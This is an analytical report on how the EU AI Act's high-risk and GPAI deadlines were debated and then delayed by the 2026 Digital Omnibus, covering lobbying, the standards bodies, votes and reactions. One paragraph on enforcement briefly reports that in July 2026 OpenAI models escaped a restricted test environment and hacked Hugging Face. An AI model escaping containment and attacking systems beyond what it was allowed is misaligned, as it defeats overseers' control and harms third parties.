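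Later events point to the process itself as a cause. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the standards bodies' technical board stopped registering new projects outside the Commission's request until the public consultation on the requested standards was over. Some of those projects answered "market-driven needs", and the pause suggests that they had been taking experts' time from the requested standards. When the bodies turned to small drafting groups in October, several key participants objected to the departure from consensus, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025).

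Companies probably caused part of the delay, and the part caused by big American companies is well documented. The evidence does not support calling companies "mainly responsible". Corporate Europe Observatory took its wider complaint, about secrecy and corporate dominance in the committee, to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. In a decision of 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but urged more transparency. She was judging the Commission's supervision and did not rule on who had delayed the standards.

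The charge also doesn't apply to all the executives who signed the letter. One signatory, Philips, had two representatives among the 143 people in the study, but most of the European companies in it had only one. Many of the smaller technology firms that signed could not have spared anyone for years of committee meetings. These firms have few lawyers to interpret the Act without a standard, so they need the standard just as much, no matter who is to blame for its absence.

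### Certainty and evidence

The executives and the civil society organisations both said they wanted legal certainty. The executives were concerned that companies did not yet know what the Act would require of them in practice. The civil society organisations wanted companies and the public to be able to rely on a law once lawmakers have adopted it, and they warned that even "targeted changes" would undermine this.

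Anna-Lena Kempf, of the law firm Pinsent Masons, told Out-Law News that all new laws bring some uncertainty at first, and that no court decisions yet showed how to interpret this one. A delay does not reduce that uncertainty, since courts can't interpret duties that nobody has to follow. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said at an IAPP event that "a delay is acceptable" but that a long one would deprive the Act of the momentum it needs to work.

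The organisations also complained of a lack of "credible evidence" in a sentence about deregulation under the name of simplification. Some summaries of the letter misreport this as a claim that nothing showed a need for delay. The criticism is fair when applied to the executives' request for simpler rules, for which they published neither proposals nor costs, but weaker against their request for time, because the standards were late and the Commission knew it.

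The organisations wanted an impact assessment and a public consultation before any change to the Act, and they cited the sustainability package as an example of what to avoid. That package included the postponement that supporters of an AI Act delay had taken as their model. The Ombudsman was already investigating whether the Commission had skipped such steps for the package, and in November 2025 she found maladministration, Euronews reported. But a full assessment and consultation could have taken up much of the thirteen months left before the high-risk duties began, and the Commission would then have struggled to get new dates into law in time.

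## How a delay became law in 2026

The Commission proposed its own delay on 19 November 2025, four and a half months after Regnier had ruled one out. On 23 September, Virkkunen said she still wanted to keep the original timetable, but that the standards had to be ready and the national authorities in place. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, reported her remarks and wrote that the Commission was already considering a stop-the-clock proposal for November or December.

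### The autumn of 2025

Mario Draghi, whose competitiveness report the executives had cited, called in September for a pause to the Act to gauge its risks, Euronews reported. A pause for that reason has no obvious end. Denmark, which then held the Council presidency, argued more narrowly. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, told Agence Europe on 10 October that companies lacked the standards and guidelines they needed, "and if they can't comply, what's the point?" Stieffatre, in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, reported that the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal also supported pausing parts of the Act, but saw little sign that Virkkunen wanted to reopen it.

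At a September round table held by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, some governments asked that any pause cover only the high-risk duties and last for a limited time. The Center warned of a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause led governments to put off naming their national authorities. The lack of these authorities later became one of the official reasons for the delay.

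By November, Virkkunen was publicly asking how to support companies "when we don't have the standards in place". Kroet's *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* described drafts that would have kept the start date for the high-risk duties and postponed only the fines, until August 2027. A week later, the Commission proposed postponing the duties themselves.

### The proposal and its moving dates

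The Digital Omnibus was a package of two proposals, one amending the AI Act and the other amending the EU's data laws. Under the AI proposal, the high-risk duties would begin only after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. They would apply six months after that confirmation for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I products. Even without the confirmation, they would apply by 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products (MacCarthy and Propp, 2025, *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*).

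If the Commission had confirmed the tools on 1 January 2027, the Annex III duties would have begun on 1 July 2027 and the Annex I duties on 1 January 2028. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have affected when the Annex III duties began, because their latest possible start date would have come first.

This was a sensible answer to the fear, which Standerski had described in June, that companies could postpone the law forever by stalling the standards. Under the proposal, stalling could delay the law only for a limited time. But the mechanism made planning difficult, since a company might learn its Annex III deadline only six months ahead. It also broke Virkkunen's own rule that companies need a year between the standards and the duties.

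CCIA Europe welcomed the delay and asked for "bolder" changes, including a higher computing-power threshold for classing GPAI models as a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The consumer federation BEUC called it deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Armangau reported both reactions in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, along with a warning from Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird that members of the Parliament might resist because the Commission had skipped the usual impact assessments and consultations.

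### Fixed dates and adoption

The Parliament and the Council both rejected the condition. They made the Commission's two latest possible start dates the only ones, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Companies gained certainty about the dates and may also have gained time. Under the proposal, the Annex III duties would have begun in mid-2027 if the standards bodies had finished at the end of 2026, as they hoped, and the Commission had confirmed the tools at once. The duties will now begin about five months after that. But they no longer wait for the standards, so another delay to the standards would leave companies less time to use them before the duties begin.

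After that, the dates caused little disagreement. The Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The main dispute was over Annex I. The Parliament wanted to move all the product laws in the annex's Section A to Section B, where the AI Act's requirements apply to a product mainly through the law for its own sector. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that this dispute held up a deal expected in late April. Observers were predicting a stalemate, heise reported, when the negotiators unexpectedly resumed talks. On 7 May they reached a provisional agreement that moved only the machinery law to Section B.

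The remaining steps took less than three months:

- On 16 June the Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its own announcement.
- On 29 June the Council gave its final approval.
- On 24 July Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared in the Official Journal.
- On 27 July it entered into force, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

The delay took 222 days to go from proposal to final approval, compared with 47 for the sustainability postponement. The sustainability directive changed only dates, whereas the Omnibus also rewrote parts of the Act.

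Support in the Parliament fell by 146 votes between March and June. The three groups furthest to the right accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The centre-right, the Socialists, the liberals and three-quarters of the Greens who voted passed the law. The Left cast more than half of the votes against. Only seven of the 73 French members who voted were in favour, although France's government had welcomed the proposal in November.

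The two members who steered the law through the Parliament described it differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, who had earlier warned against a long delay, said the aim was to provide legal certainty while "preserving the AI Act's architecture".

### Request and result

The executives got part of the delay they had asked for on high-risk systems and none of it on GPAI models.

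| Duties | Delay requested | Delay adopted | Date that now applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of new GPAI models | 24 months | None | 2 August 2025 |
| Annex III high-risk systems | 24 months | 16 months | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products | 24 months, if the request covered them | 12 months | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency rules | Unclear | None, except 4 months for marking the output of existing generative systems | 2 August 2026 (exception: 2 December 2026) |

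The Annex I delay is twelve months, as the law firm Cooley says, because the duties were originally due in August 2027. Some accounts give it as 24 months, which makes it look as though the executives got the two years they wanted for products. MacCarthy and Propp used that figure when they described the proposal because they were counting from August 2026.

The delay also lets more AI systems remain exempt after the high-risk duties begin. A high-risk system that is on the market before then is exempt until its design changes significantly. Lawmakers moved this cut-off along with the starting dates, and clarified that one unit sold in time also covers later units of the same type and model. For example, a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 would have missed the original cut-off by fifteen months. Under the new cut-off, an employer could buy it in 2029 without its provider having to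 meet any of the high-risk duties, provided the design had stayed the same. AI products change often, which may limit the exemption in practice. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

Lawmakers also simplified some of the rules, as the signatories had wanted. They narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that an AI function that only assists users or improves a product's performance does not make the product high-risk. They softened the duty to train staff in AI. They also extended some of the concessions for small firms to companies with fewer than 750 employees and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. This extension could help some of the younger technology companies that signed the letter, but Airbus and Mercedes-Benz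 are too large to qualify.

### What nobody had asked for

Two new prohibitions came with the delay. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission's proposal contained neither ban. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the Council and the Parliament added them in March 2026 after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI.

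The bans cover purpose-built "nudifier" apps, and also general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Black Forest Labs, a signatory that makes image generators, therefore has a new reason to check its safeguards.

The law also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the GPAI rules. The office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, as well as those in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can carry out inspections and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing infringements, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Mistral had asked for a delay of the GPAI rules, but their deadline did not change.

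The Commission's power to fine GPAI providers began on 2 August 2026, as planned, but enforcement has started slowly. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case was legally unclear because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

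### Standards and governments

The European Parliament and Council explained the delay in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs of the regulation. They wrote that standards and guidance were late, that member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and that keeping the original date was not justified given the resulting costs. The stated reasons may have been convenient, but they fit the new timetable fairly well, since the standards bodies were aiming for the end of 2026 and the Annex III duties now begin about a year after that.

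The standards were already late when the Commission refused a pause in July 2025, but two things had changed by November. Many member states had missed the August deadline for naming their authorities. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of testing and certification companies, told Armangau that governments could not approve the bodies that check high-risk systems until those authorities existed. In October the standards bodies had also set a target date later than the original Annex III deadline, so the Commission could no longer expect the standards in time.

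Governments also had votes in the Council, unlike companies. The Czech Republic had wanted a delay since June, and Denmark used its presidency to press for one. The Next Web reported that Germany had pushed for lighter rules independently of the companies. Some of these governments may have wanted relief because they were running late themselves, as well as because their companies were having difficulties. Even without the executives' letter, the missing standards and the governments' support together would probably have been enough to delay the high-risk rules.

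### Washington and the American companies

The US government's influence is harder to judge. MacCarthy and Propp argue that the Commission was responding mainly to European fears about competitiveness. They point out that the package did not change the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act, the two laws the Trump administration was most likely to target. The Commission also fined the social network X €120 million on 5 December, less than three weeks after proposing the delay. This is good evidence that the Commission was not giving way to Washington on everything, but weaker evidence about the AI Act, where a concession was easier to make because many European governments wanted it too.

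In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* made the opposite case. The two campaign groups compared the Commission's proposed changes with papers by technology companies and their associations, and quoted three of those papers on the delay. CCIA Europe wanted the Act delayed until at least twelve months after guidance, codes or standards became available. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, wanted the high-risk rules delayed until at least twelve months after the standards became available. Meta wanted to pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act to allow "meaningful reforms". The groups concluded that a year-long campaign by the companies and the Trump administration had "clearly paid off".

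Matching requests to outcomes in this way cannot show that the companies got something similar to what they wanted because they asked for it, particularly when the Czech and Danish governments had made similar requests. The delay also only loosely matches what was requested. For Annex III systems, the Commission offered six months after the standards, half of what the two associations wanted, and it did not pause the whole Act as Meta had asked.

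Another of the study's examples is stronger evidence of lobbying. A provider can decide that a system used in a sensitive area is not high-risk, but must then list it in a public database. DigitalEurope and another association, Dot Europe, asked the Commission to drop this requirement, and the Commission proposed to do so. Missing standards don't explain that proposal, so lobbying is a more plausible cause. The Parliament and the Council rejected the proposal and kept the listing in a shorter form, which suggests that the companies had less influence on the final law than on the proposal.

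DigitalEurope has rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims, though possibly not those in the January study. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* records the rejection in its account of a second report, from February, about lobbying against a planned law on addictive features in social media. The Centre combined the replies of organisations that had commented on both reports, so DigitalEurope's answer may cover both. For the second report, CCIA declined to comment and Meta did not respond.

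### The executives' letters

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl did not mention the July 2025 letter, but they were writing about American technology companies, so the omission is weak evidence about whether the letter mattered. Kroet reports that the Commission repeatedly said it was not giving in to outside pressure, but it would have said so even if it were.

The outcome suggests that the letter played a small role. Lawmakers did not grant its most distinctive request, a full two-year delay of both the GPAI and the high-risk rules. They did allow more time for high-risk systems because the standards were late, but several governments had wanted this before the executives wrote. The letter may still have made a delay easier to propose by showing that well-known European manufacturers and banks, as well as American technology companies, wanted one, though no document or official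 account has confirmed this so far.

Some of the same companies lobbied again in 2026. On 5 May, newspapers in eight countries published an article by the seven chief executives in the standing lobby group, including those of Airbus, ASML, Mistral and Siemens AG. They complained of "stifling, unnecessarily complex and often overlapping rules". They asked for a permanent forum with political leaders and for "agile guardrails" in place of detailed requirements. They did not name the AI Act or ask for a delay in the article, which ASML (2026) published in full.

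The deal came two days later, and some of the group had met von der Leyen in late April. Despite the timing, the article cannot have led to the new dates, because the Parliament and the Council had both settled on fixed dates in March. If the seven influenced anything, it was more likely the dispute over industrial products, which was still open and directly affected companies such as Siemens.

### Verdicts on the law

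Nine civil society organisations, including Amnesty International, EDRi and Access Now, published a joint analysis of the final deal. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises the analysis, states that "The AI Omnibus should not have happened." The organisations object that people will go longer without the Act's safeguards on AI in hiring, policing and public services. They also fear that the deal sets a precedent for companies to treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it.

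The organisations criticising the machinery change have good reason to worry that machinery law will miss effects on workers, such as monitoring and the pace of work. The Commission must write equivalent health and safety requirements into machinery law by August 2028, so the change does not leave AI in machines unregulated. But the list of AI Act articles it has to carry over covers mainly what providers must do, and leaves out Article 26, which sets the duties of deployers, including employers.

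Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, was disappointed that the changes did too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she called them "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that the EU had only given itself more time. She is right that most of the high-risk requirements survived, but the delay is more than cosmetic because it will permanently exempt some systems.

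Nobody appears to have proposed a further delay between July and early December 2026. The Parliament's research service still expected the Act to take full effect in 2028, according to a timeline it updated on 21 October. By then, members of the Parliament were proposing new AI liability rules, and in November civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement.
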